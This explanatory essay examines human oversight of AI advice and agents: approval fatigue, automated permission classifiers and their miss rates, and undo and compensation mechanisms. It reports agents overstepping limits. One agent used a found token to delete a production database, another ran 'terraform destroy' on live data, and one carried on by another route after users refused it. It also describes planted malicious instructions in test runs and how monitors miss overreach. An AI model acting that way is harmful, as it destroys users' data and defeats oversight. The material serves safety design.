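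The evidence that answering first did harm is also weaker than the evidence that it didn't help. The two groups' accuracy changed differently across the four blocks (p = 0.037), but the gap in the last block was about one sound in ten. Judging by the published averages and spreads, a simple test of that gap alone would probably not be statistically significant.

### Clinicians who consulted the AI before or after their own assessment

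A 2026 trial in *npj Digital Medicine* gave a much more favourable picture of clinicians working with AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American clinicians work through up to six written cases with a customised GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis first, and the other wrote their own first. In both groups, the AI could then set out where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and briefly critique each diagnosis.

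Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI. No group revised its answers without AI, so some of that gain may come from looking at the case again. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than the others.

These results conflict less with the heart-sound experiment than they seem to. Neither study found that answering first led to better decisions. They differ on whether the AI helped at all, and the main reason is probably how accurate each AI was. The AI in the *npj* trial scored 87% or 90% alone (the paper gives both figures), so clinicians usually did better by moving towards its answer. The heart-sound AI was right on only half the sounds overall.

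The kind of advice may matter too. A doctor told only that a sound is "abnormal" can do little more than replay it, whereas one given a list of findings for and against each diagnosis can compare them with the case. The *npj* trial can't be used to measure how much the critiques helped, because both groups had access to them.

Something similar may explain why answering first helped the trainee teachers. Their scenarios contained evidence that contradicted the bad advice, so trainees who had already worked through that evidence had grounds for keeping their answer. Answering first may protect people from bad advice only when they can give reasons for their answer.

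In the *npj* trial, the AI was also sometimes influenced by the answers clinicians had pasted into the chat, despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of cases where clinicians answered first, all three of their diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A clinician could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. A system that asks for the user's answer first should therefore generate its own answer without access to the user's.

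### Practice on the AI's mistakes

Training targets complacency by trying to change what people expect from the AI before they start, whereas forcing interrupts them at each decision. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not always completely.

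Evidence from newer AI systems is mostly indirect. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early followed its advice less, and point out that this can make people too reluctant to use it. In their own experiments, people classified tissue samples for an invented disease with help from a biased AI. Telling them that the AI was wrong 20% of the time protected them better than telling them it was right 80% of the time. A general warning helped too, but people who got it still made more errors than people who had no AI.

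Practice probably works best when it teaches people where an AI fails as well as how often. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2019 study in which teams did better when people understood the AI's strengths and weaknesses, even though its accuracy stayed the same. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites similar evidence that people and AI are more likely to do better together than apart if the people have learned what each is good at.

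The refund office could have the clerk practice on 20 old claims, with the correct decision shown after each one. The set should include handwritten dates that the AI misread and typed ones that it read correctly, so that she doesn't learn to distrust it on everything. The office should also tell her the AI's real error rate, because a practice set full of mistakes would make the AI look far worse than it is.

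*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) separates three ways feedback can fail to change behaviour: people may not change their beliefs about the AI, may change them too little, or may change them but rely on it as before. A clerk who still expects the AI to read handwriting well may need a running tally of its mistakes. If she knows it reads handwriting badly but accepts the dates it gives anyway, more feedback is unlikely to help, and she may need a rule such as "always read handwritten dates yourself".

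### Having the AI argue both sides

An AI that presents only the case for its own answer, as the agent in the Anthropic trial usually did, leaves the user to think of objections. If it argues both sides, the user sees the objections but may also be persuaded by a good argument against a right answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* reports that contrastive explanations, which set one answer against an alternative, reduce overreliance but increase under-reliance.

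Showing two possible answers has a similar weakness. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this kind of help, called "Top-2", on 122 questions where confidence was low. People's accuracy rose by 17 points on the questions the AI got right. On those it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5 points, which could have been chance.

An AI can also ask for the user's view in conversation before giving its own. This might work less well than having the user answer on a form first, since analysts in the Anthropic trial often gave up a position once the agent argued against it.

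### What forcing costs

Making people form their own judgment first takes time. In the *npj* trial, cases took an average of 631 seconds when the AI's input came first and 688 when it came second. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six clinicians who hadn't followed the instructions.

People who have committed to an answer may also reject good advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right, and found it less useful. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images before seeing an AI's answer. They rejected its advice in 104 of the 499 cases where it disagreed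 with them, and were wrong in 71 of those. The advice still helped overall, since clinicians corrected 384 errors after seeing it and lost 46 right answers.

The refund office can estimate where the benefits of forcing outweigh these drawbacks. Suppose forcing has the effects implied by the meal experiment, so the clerk accepts a quarter fewer wrong recommendations but rejects an extra 5% of the right ones. As before, she normally accepts 60% of wrong recommendations, a missed error costs $50 and overturning a right recommendation costs $10.

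| | Routine claims (800) | Foreign receipts (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by catching more errors | $60 | $315 |
| Lost by rejecting good advice | $396 | $79 |
| Net effect before the clerk's time | −$336 | +$236 |

Forcing loses money on routine claims even if it takes no time. It gains $1.18 per claim on foreign receipts, enough to pay for a little over two minutes of the clerk's time. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest using forcing only on the small share of decisions where it is likely to improve the result, chosen partly by how uncertain the AI is.

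There are two reasons to ask for independent answers a little more often than this calculation suggests. Schlicker and colleagues point out that making their own assessments may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills. Recorded first answers also let an organisation count disagreements, which the doctors in the heart-sound experiment evidently didn't do. If the clerk answers first on a random sample of claims each week, the office could see from a sudden rise in disagreements that something has changed, even if she assumed that she was the one who was wrong each time.

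## Approval prompts for AI agents and why people stop reading them

An agent that waits for approval gives a person actions to judge instead of recommendations, sometimes hundreds of them in a day. Suppose the refund office's developer asks a coding agent to find out why the claims system misreads dates. One approval works like this:

1. The agent decides to run a script and proposes the command `python3 setup.py`.
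2. The software holds the command and shows its text, often with a short description that the agent wrote.
3. The developer allows it once, allows commands like it always, or refuses.
4. If she allows it, the software runs the command and the agent reads the result. If she refuses, the agent receives a notice and usually looks for another way to do the job.

The text names the script but doesn't describe what it does, so she can't judge it without opening the file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses this command as an example of an uninformative prompt. It collected 290 reports about agents and users' files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt hadn't made the effect clear (a few reports involved both). The agent's description may not help either, since an agent can give a calm reason for a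 dangerous command. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to building agent software, therefore recommends showing the software's own warning above the agent's words.

"Allow always" can grant far more access than the developer intends. If she chooses it for every command that starts with `python3`, the agent can run any Python program from then on, including one it just wrote.

Refusing a request is ambiguous too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). One had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The developer couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. The researchers argue that tools should let users distinguish between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach.

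### Rare danger and frequent prompts

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many requests to approve an agent's actions. It happens partly because careful reading takes a lot of time and rarely turns up anything dangerous. If a developer sees 100 prompts a day and one in 2,000 is dangerous, she sees about one dangerous command a month. Reading each prompt properly takes 15 seconds, which adds up to 25 minutes a day, or more than eight hours over 20 working days. At $60 an hour, that costs $500 for each dangerous command she reads. The expense is worthwhile if the command would wipe a claims database, but not if it would only delete a few test files.

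Dangerous commands, like fraudulent refund claims, are so rare that she is unlikely to learn from experience to keep reading. There is a 37% chance that she sees no dangerous command in a given month. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and concludes that sending a person more actions to review can make an agent less safe.

Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in a follow-up survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so respondents were probably less careful than they said. But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That is a sensible way to ration attention if prompts make such requests easy to spot, but most don't.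 According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical prompt in real products is a raw command on a single line.

### What users of Claude Code approve

The largest body of data comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August when the company made an automated reviewer, called auto mode, the default on most plans for its coding agent. Users of the agent approved 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit practically anything.

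The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if only one in 100 deserved a refusal. Acceptance rates have the same weakness.

Anthropic contrasts the 97% with how users responded to plans, the outlines an agent sometimes presents before it starts work. Users rejected 39% of them. This shows that the same people don't accept everything they are shown, but it is weaker evidence that they pay too little attention to commands. Rejecting a plan may just be a way of asking for changes, and plans contain choices that users have opinions about, unlike most file listings.

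### A planted command for 1,053 testers

Measuring attention requires a prompt that people ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the answer. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, the model that decides in auto mode whether an action may go ahead. Its totals imply this table:

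| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. If the testers had also checked everything the classifier allowed, they would have caught only 6 more.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the commands at random, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quick clickers from the start. More importantly, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, which fatigue within the session can't explain. They may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened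 to somebody else's test environment.

That last possibility is the main reason to doubt the 13.6%. Testers weren't working on their own projects and risked only their time. A developer whose own files are at risk might do much better. But a swapped-in command probably had little to do with the task, which should have made it easier to notice than a real mistake.

Anthropic also sells the product, chose the commands and had already decided that interruptions were a problem. That doesn't make the result false, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for small design choices to explain. Anthropic's staff also seem to believe the result. Willison, an independent developer, quotes one as saying that almost everyone there uses auto mode. But the study shows only that the classifier is better than inattentive people at spotting blatant danger. It gives no figure for harmless commands, and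 a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

People did far better in another experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. People who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones.

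Their task was easier in several ways. They had 18 prompts, all in plain language, and should have refused more than a third of them. The unwanted actions were also milder than Anthropic's dangerous commands, so some approvals were a matter of taste. For example, 88% of the people who approved actions one by one let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight.

In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and showed people only the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones. People blocked 53.9% of these unwanted actions, no better than the first group, even though most of the actions they saw were unwanted. This suggests that the rarity of unwanted actions isn't the whole problem, and that showing fewer prompts may be necessary to get people to pay attention but isn't enough.

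Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker than its experiment. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data, and had a model grade the harm. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have done different work.

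The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions. Suppose the system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because a blocked command itself triggers a flag. Serious harm would then have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. Anthropic doesn't publish the real flagging rates.

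### Handing the approval to a classifier

Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, another maker of coding agents, give the same reason as Anthropic for moving to automated review, which is that people stop reading after enough prompts. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes its system. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without review. A classifier reviews everything else, except actions that the user's own narrow rules already allow. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A fast first stage answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged.

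| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 from staff use) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false blocks but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where somebody had noticed the problem, so the classifier might do better or worse on overreach that nobody noticed.

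When the software blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and the agent tries a safer way, so a false block usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops and asks the user.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't clearly agreed to overwriting the project's shared history.

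Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automated reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on tasks that deliberately leave the limits of a request ambiguous. The tasks come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). For example, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say that colleagues' files are off limits. The reviewers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that exceeded those limits and blocked 10% to 37% of the permitted ones.

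These results don't contradict the 89%, because Anthropic's planted commands were blatant and these were not. For 132 of the 143 actions that went too far, the rule they broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. No reviewer, human or automated, could have known it. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated the limits, and submitted the same actions again:

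| Reviewer | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than a busy user's instructions will be. Even so, the effect is much larger than any improvement from using a stronger model. Stronger models missed slightly more for Codex and Qwen Code. For Claude Code, the stronger model refused to judge the harder cases, and the software counts a refusal as a block.

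Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. They redid the tasks with the extra sentence and proposed no out-of-bounds actions in 384 runs. A developer may improve safety more by spending ten seconds adding "delete only my own files, and only in the test folder" than by reading the next 50 prompts.

Some errors remained because the reviewers lacked relevant information. For example, a command to cancel job 4127 doesn't show who owns the job, and the Claude Code and Qwen Code reviewers don't read the earlier output that shows it. In a separate test with the limits stated, reviewing models missed 60% of the wrongful job cancellations without such output and 4% with it.

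Giving a reviewer more information can mislead them if it is wrong. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models look for security flaws in code, with notes from an analysis tool. When notes wrongly indicated that a safety check was present, the share of real flaws the models found was up to 19 percentage points lower than with true notes. When notes wrongly indicated that a check was missing, the models usually looked for it and found it. The missed flaws resemble the omission errors people make when an automated aid gives no warning.

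Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Having one model verify each note in a separate step raised its accuracy under false reassurance by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance. The study concerned code audits rather than permissions, but an automated approver could likewise trust a false "backup completed" message in a log.

### Limits that don't depend on a click

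A designer can also reduce how much a person or model has to judge by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can work freely but can't reach anything outside. The refund office's developer could give the agent a copy of the claims system with invented customers and no connection to the bank. The agent then needs no approval to run a script, because the script can't pay anybody. Anthropic notes that sandboxes take work to maintain because each new ability needs configuring and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation. A careless opening in the sandbox can also remove the protection while people still rely on it.

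Fixed prohibitions suit actions that nobody should approve in a hurry. In auto mode, the classifier is designed never to approve sending secrets or private code to an outside destination, even if the user asks. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Many people say they would set similar limits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said the same of full administrator rights.

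But people seem reluctant to turn these views into rules. Before the day began, a third group in Yan's experiment set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Even for reading private data, which the day's tasks never required, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions, and the group blocked only about 40% overall. They reported feeling as much in control as the other groups did. An office that wants a firm limit should probably set it as the default rather than wait for each user to choose it.

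Reviewing a plan lets the user decide when she has something to contribute. The developer can see from the plan that the agent would rewrite the date field in the live database, which she might miss when approving the fortieth command. Rejecting the change at that stage also wastes less work. But the agent can depart from the plan unless the software checks each action against it, and people reviewing plans can miss errors too, as they did in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues.

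These measures work better together. Suppose the office's agent takes 1,000 actions that need review and five are dangerous. If a person reviews them all, one prompt in 200 is for a dangerous action. With the error rates from Anthropic's engineering post, the classifier would block about four of the dangerous actions and four harmless ones. If the software then sent those eight to the developer, half of her prompts would be for dangerous actions, and she'd have time to read them. She might still approve some of the dangerous ones, judging by the people in Yan's second group. About one dangerous action would also get past the classifier, and a sandbox or a fixed prohibition would have to guard against it.

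### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users often stop approving individual actions but keep supervising the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had passed 40%. Over the same span, users also interrupted the agent more often, rising from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.

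Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but there are other explanations, some of which Anthropic mentions. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. Someone who approves every action also has less need to interrupt, because they can stop the agent by refusing. The Decoder summarized the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often, which is also fair, since they don't interrupt about 91% of turns.

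Anthropic also had its model Claude infer the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). These results don't suggest that users were mainly catching dangerous actions.

Anthropic uses this to argue that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because that would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The later tester study supports this for routine work, though it comes from the same company. But interrupting an agent, like switching it off, can't reverse a payment or restore a deleted database. Somebody has to check such actions beforehand, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

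## Making an AI's actions recoverable

When an agent deletes a record or sends a payment, the change remains after the conversation ends, whereas a user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that an early mistake of this kind can also limit which corrections are possible later. So before an agent acts, whoever deploys it has to prepare a way to undo the action.

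Interface designers valued undo long before there were AI agents. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman included easy reversal of actions in his well-known list of interface rules. He reasoned that people worry less and are more willing to explore when they know they can undo a mistake. In 2019, Saleema Amershi and colleagues published 18 guidelines for AI products, which include making it easy to dismiss unwanted help and to edit, refine or recover when the AI is wrong. This kind of advice works best when the user sees the mistake on the screen, but an agent may make mistakes while nobody is watching, in a system that belongs to someone else.

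### What to save before the agent acts

| Mechanism | What must exist beforehand | Who can trigger the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Draft or preview | The proposed change, kept apart from live data | The person reviewing it, by discarding it |
| Delayed execution | A queue that holds the action until a set time | Anyone with the right to cancel before then |
| Soft deletion | The deleted data, hidden but intact | The user, support staff or the storage provider |
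| Snapshot or version history | A full copy of the earlier state | Anyone with the right to write it back |
| Transaction | A log of the old values | The program, until it makes the changes permanent |
| Compensation | A counter-action and the details it needs | The software running the job, or a person |

When an agent works in a draft, it writes its change separately from the live version, the software shows the differences, and a person publishes or discards the draft. Discarding it leaves the live version unchanged. But the review catches mistakes only if the person reads the differences, and people often approve prompts without reading them.

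With delayed execution, the system accepts an action but waits before carrying it out. Gmail, for example, can hold a sent message for up to 30 seconds. The refund office could hold all payments until the evening, so that a clerk who spots a mistake at lunch can cancel one without involving the bank, but every customer with a valid claim would wait longer.

Soft deletion hides data and destroys it only after a set period. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter of its handbook on running large systems, describes several layers of soft deletion. Users can restore a message from the trash, and support staff can restore it if the user has emptied the trash. A cloud provider can also keep a hidden copy of data that a customer's program has deleted, which Google calls lazy deletion.

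Every route to the data needs the same protection. The hosting company Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but deleted data immediately when the command came through its programming interface. In April 2026, according to Railway, a customer's AI agent found an access token on a developer's machine and used it to delete a production database through that interface (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, far more than the agent's work required. Railway recovered the data, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the interface would now wait 48 hours too.

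A snapshot is a copy of the whole state at one moment, and a version history is a series of earlier states. The copy has to be stored where the mistake it protects against can't affect it. Google warns that keeping several live copies in sync is no substitute for a backup, because a mistaken deletion spreads to all of them, probably before anyone can stop it. Version histories can fail too, because some systems erase an item's history when someone deletes the item.

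Restoring an agent's environment also leaves its memory out of date. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) save both the environment and the agent's working context before each action. If a reviewing model flags a mistake, the software restores both to an earlier point but keeps notes on what failed. The agent might repeat its mistake without the notes, but if it kept its whole memory it might rely on progress that the rollback had erased. The method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points on three benchmarks, but it only works in environments that software can rewind, which excludes banks.

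A database transaction groups several changes so that either all take effect or none do. The database logs the old values, makes the changes and then commits them, which makes them permanent. Before the commit, the program can cancel the transaction, and the database restores the old values. After the commit, the changes can't be undone this way, even if someone discovers that the decision was wrong. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) describes such transactions as committed "erroneously", even though the database worked correctly, and proposes compensation as the remedy.

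### Sagas and compensating actions

Compensation became important for jobs that were too long for a single transaction. A database usually locks the data that a transaction is using, so a job that takes hours keeps everyone else waiting. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting such a job into short transactions, each with a compensating transaction that cancels its effect. They called the whole series a saga. If the steps are T1 to Tn and the compensations are C1 to Cn−1, the system guarantees one of two sequences:

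T1, T2, ..., Tn

T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1

Either every step succeeds, or the system stops after step j and compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. A refund could work like this:

1. T1 takes $200 from the month's refund budget. C1 adds $200 back.
2. T2 sends $200 to the customer. C2 asks for the money back.
3. T3 enters the refund in the accounts.

If T3 fails, the software runs C2 and then C1. C1 has to add $200 to the current budget, because writing back the old total would erase any other refunds made in the meantime. Similarly, in Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline example, the system cancels a booking by subtracting one from the current number of reservations, because other customers may have booked or cancelled after that booking was made.

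The system must log which compensation undoes each step, with details such as the amount and the account. It also needs a safe copy of the compensating program, or a crash could destroy the means of undoing the work. A compensation can also fail, perhaps because of a bug. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest keeping an alternative version that reaches the same result by another method, or having a programmer repair the fault by hand.

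Some compensations don't restore the original state. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest following a mistaken letter with a second one that explains the problem, but doubt that anything can undo firing a missile. In Oxide's software, if a job to delete a disk fails partway, the compensation marks the disk as faulted instead of returning it to its earlier state, because other steps have already made it unusable.

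It therefore makes sense to put the step that is hardest to undo last. If the office entered the refund in its accounts before sending the money, a failed entry would never force it to ask a customer for money back. But the saga's guarantee covers only jobs that fail partway. If an auditor later finds that the customer wasn't entitled to the refund, the job has already finished, and its last step has no compensation. To correct wrong decisions as well as technical failures, the office needs a compensation for that step too.

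### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose labelling an agent's actions by how far people can undo them. The examples in this table come from the imaginary refund office:

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | Read a claim | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The actor can restore the exact earlier state | Edit a private note after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
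| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Issue a voucher that the office can cancel | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Lock a customer out of an account | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Send a customer's bank details to a stranger | Never act alone |

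An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

1. The system has a complete record of the earlier state.
2. The actor can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two. The scheme classes any unrecognised action as R4. The classes don't measure how serious an action is, since even a compensable action can do a lot of harm before anyone compensates for it. An office needs to know both an action's class and its seriousness to decide how sure an AI should be before it acts without a person.

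Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. They put 333 in R0 (changes nothing), 31 in R1 (restorable), 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4 (irreversible). Of the 203 tools that change anything, they labelled 57% irreversible and only 15% restorable.

These labels are drafts, and Waghmare and Sufi admit that the evidence for them is weak. They wrote the labels with AI help, and Sufi was the only reviewer, rating 148 tools from a sample of 150, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. Only 75 of those ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 were higher. Sufi kept one of the 31 tools labelled R1 in that class and moved the other 30 higher. This disagreement is worrying because R1 is the only class in which the suggested policy lets an agent change something without permission or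 a budget.

Waghmare and Sufi also checked when a gate based on the classes would have required approval in 2,158 recorded test runs of an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 of the runs, the testers had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find. Waghmare and Sufi could link a successful attack to a particular action in 29 runs. The gate would have required approval before all 29 actions, while a simple rule requiring approval before any change would have caught 18. The gate would have caught the other 11 only because it treated fetching a web page as a way that private data could leak.

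In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have produced 1,904 prompts and the simple rule 1,895. Sorting actions by reversibility therefore didn't reduce the number of prompts in these tests, although reducing prompts is one of the main reasons an office might want to sort actions this way. The replay can't show whether people would have refused the attacks, since nobody answered the prompts.

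### When undo erases someone else's work

In another experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had software edit a file, in some cases made a later edit that stood in for a colleague's work, and then tried three ways of undoing the first edit. They used four versions of the file, and all four gave the same results:

| Method | No later edit | Later edit to another paragraph | Later edit to the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
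| Restore the whole snapshot | Recovers the original | Erases the later edit | Erases the later edit |
| Restore only if nothing has changed since | Recovers the original | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
| Merge the versions | Recovers the original | Removes only the first edit | Leaves the file alone |

Restoring the snapshot brought back the original file every time, so a test that checked only for that would have passed every time. The same thing happened in a database. The agent's tool created a table, and someone else's data then went into it. Deleting the table to undo the tool's work left the database looking exactly as it had at the start, but also deleted that data.

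The documented undo for one tool reversed the latest change in Git, a system programmers use to track versions of their code. If a colleague had made a change after the agent did, the undo removed the colleague's change from the project's current history and left the agent's in place.

Whether an action is reversible also depends on the software it happens in. After a browser tab with unsaved text in a simple text box was closed, the text could be recovered in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. In a richer text editor, all three browsers lost the text. Giving "close tab" a single label, reversible or irreversible, would therefore be wrong in some browsers. Waghmare and Sufi chose these small tests to probe particular claims, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in practice.

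The refund office could have its software check whether anything has changed since the agent acted before undoing the action. If nothing has, the software can restore the old state by itself. Otherwise, it should show a person both versions. Involving a person is slower, but overwriting a colleague's correction would create a second error that nobody is looking for.

### Noticing the error in time

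An undo option is useless if it expires before anyone notices the mistake. The share of errors that people can recover is therefore the probability that they detect an error before the undo window closes. Suppose an error that nobody has noticed yet is equally likely to come to light on any given day, however old it is. Detection times then follow an exponential distribution:

recovered share = 1 − e^(−undo window ÷ average detection time)

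If errors take two days to detect on average, a 30-second delay recovers only about 0.02% of them, and a seven-day window recovers about 97%. The share recovered depends only on the ratio of the window to the average detection time. With a 48-hour window, halving the average detection time to one day raises the share from 63% to 86%, and doubling the window instead would have the same effect.

Real detection times are probably less regular. People notice an empty database within minutes, but a slightly wrong figure may go unnoticed for months. Suppose that 90% of errors take two hours to notice on average and the other 10% take about 19 days. The overall average is still two days, but the results are different:

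| Undo window | Exponential detection times | Mostly fast, some slow |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 48 hours | 63% | 91% |
| 7 days | 97% | 93% |
| 30 days | More than 99.9% | 98% |

An office shouldn't base its recovery window only on the average time it takes to notice an error. It should record how long each error took to notice and look closely at those that took longest. A study of 19 data recoveries at Google found that the hardest cases involved gradual damage discovered weeks or months after the faulty software was released.

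How soon the refund office detects a mistake depends on who loses from it. A customer whose valid claim was refused has a reason to complain, but one who was paid twice may never mention it, so the office will find out only when an auditor checks. The same window for reversing decisions could therefore be long enough to catch wrong refusals but too short to catch wrong payments.

Google says most data problems and account hijackings are discovered within 60 days, and deletion delays usually last 15 to 60 days. Netflix can recover deleted data for 30 days, according to InfoQ (2025). Longer windows need more storage and keep data that people may have wanted deleted. They also leave more time for others to build on the mistake, which makes it harder to restore the old state without erasing later work.

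Detecting errors sooner avoids these drawbacks. Gmail runs automatic checks on its stored data, most of them daily, and its developers expect to learn within 24 hours if a bug has made the data inconsistent. A 48-hour window is enough for errors that such checks can find, if somebody acts on the alert the same day.

### An agent deletes 2.5 years of coursework

On 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website when the agent destroyed a different system, which held 2.5 years of homework, projects and scores from DataTalks.Club courses. He described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata.

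Grigorev managed both systems with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a record of what exists. Claude had advised him to keep the two systems separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The deletion then happened in five steps:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left Terraform's record on the old one. Terraform concluded that nothing existed and started building duplicates.
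2. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform files to the new computer. The agent unpacked them and replaced the current record with the old one, which described the live course platform.
4. The agent said that it would be cleaner to delete everything through Terraform, and ran `terraform destroy`. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and didn't stop it.
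5. Terraform deleted everything in the old record, including the database, the network and the servers. The automatic snapshots went with the database.

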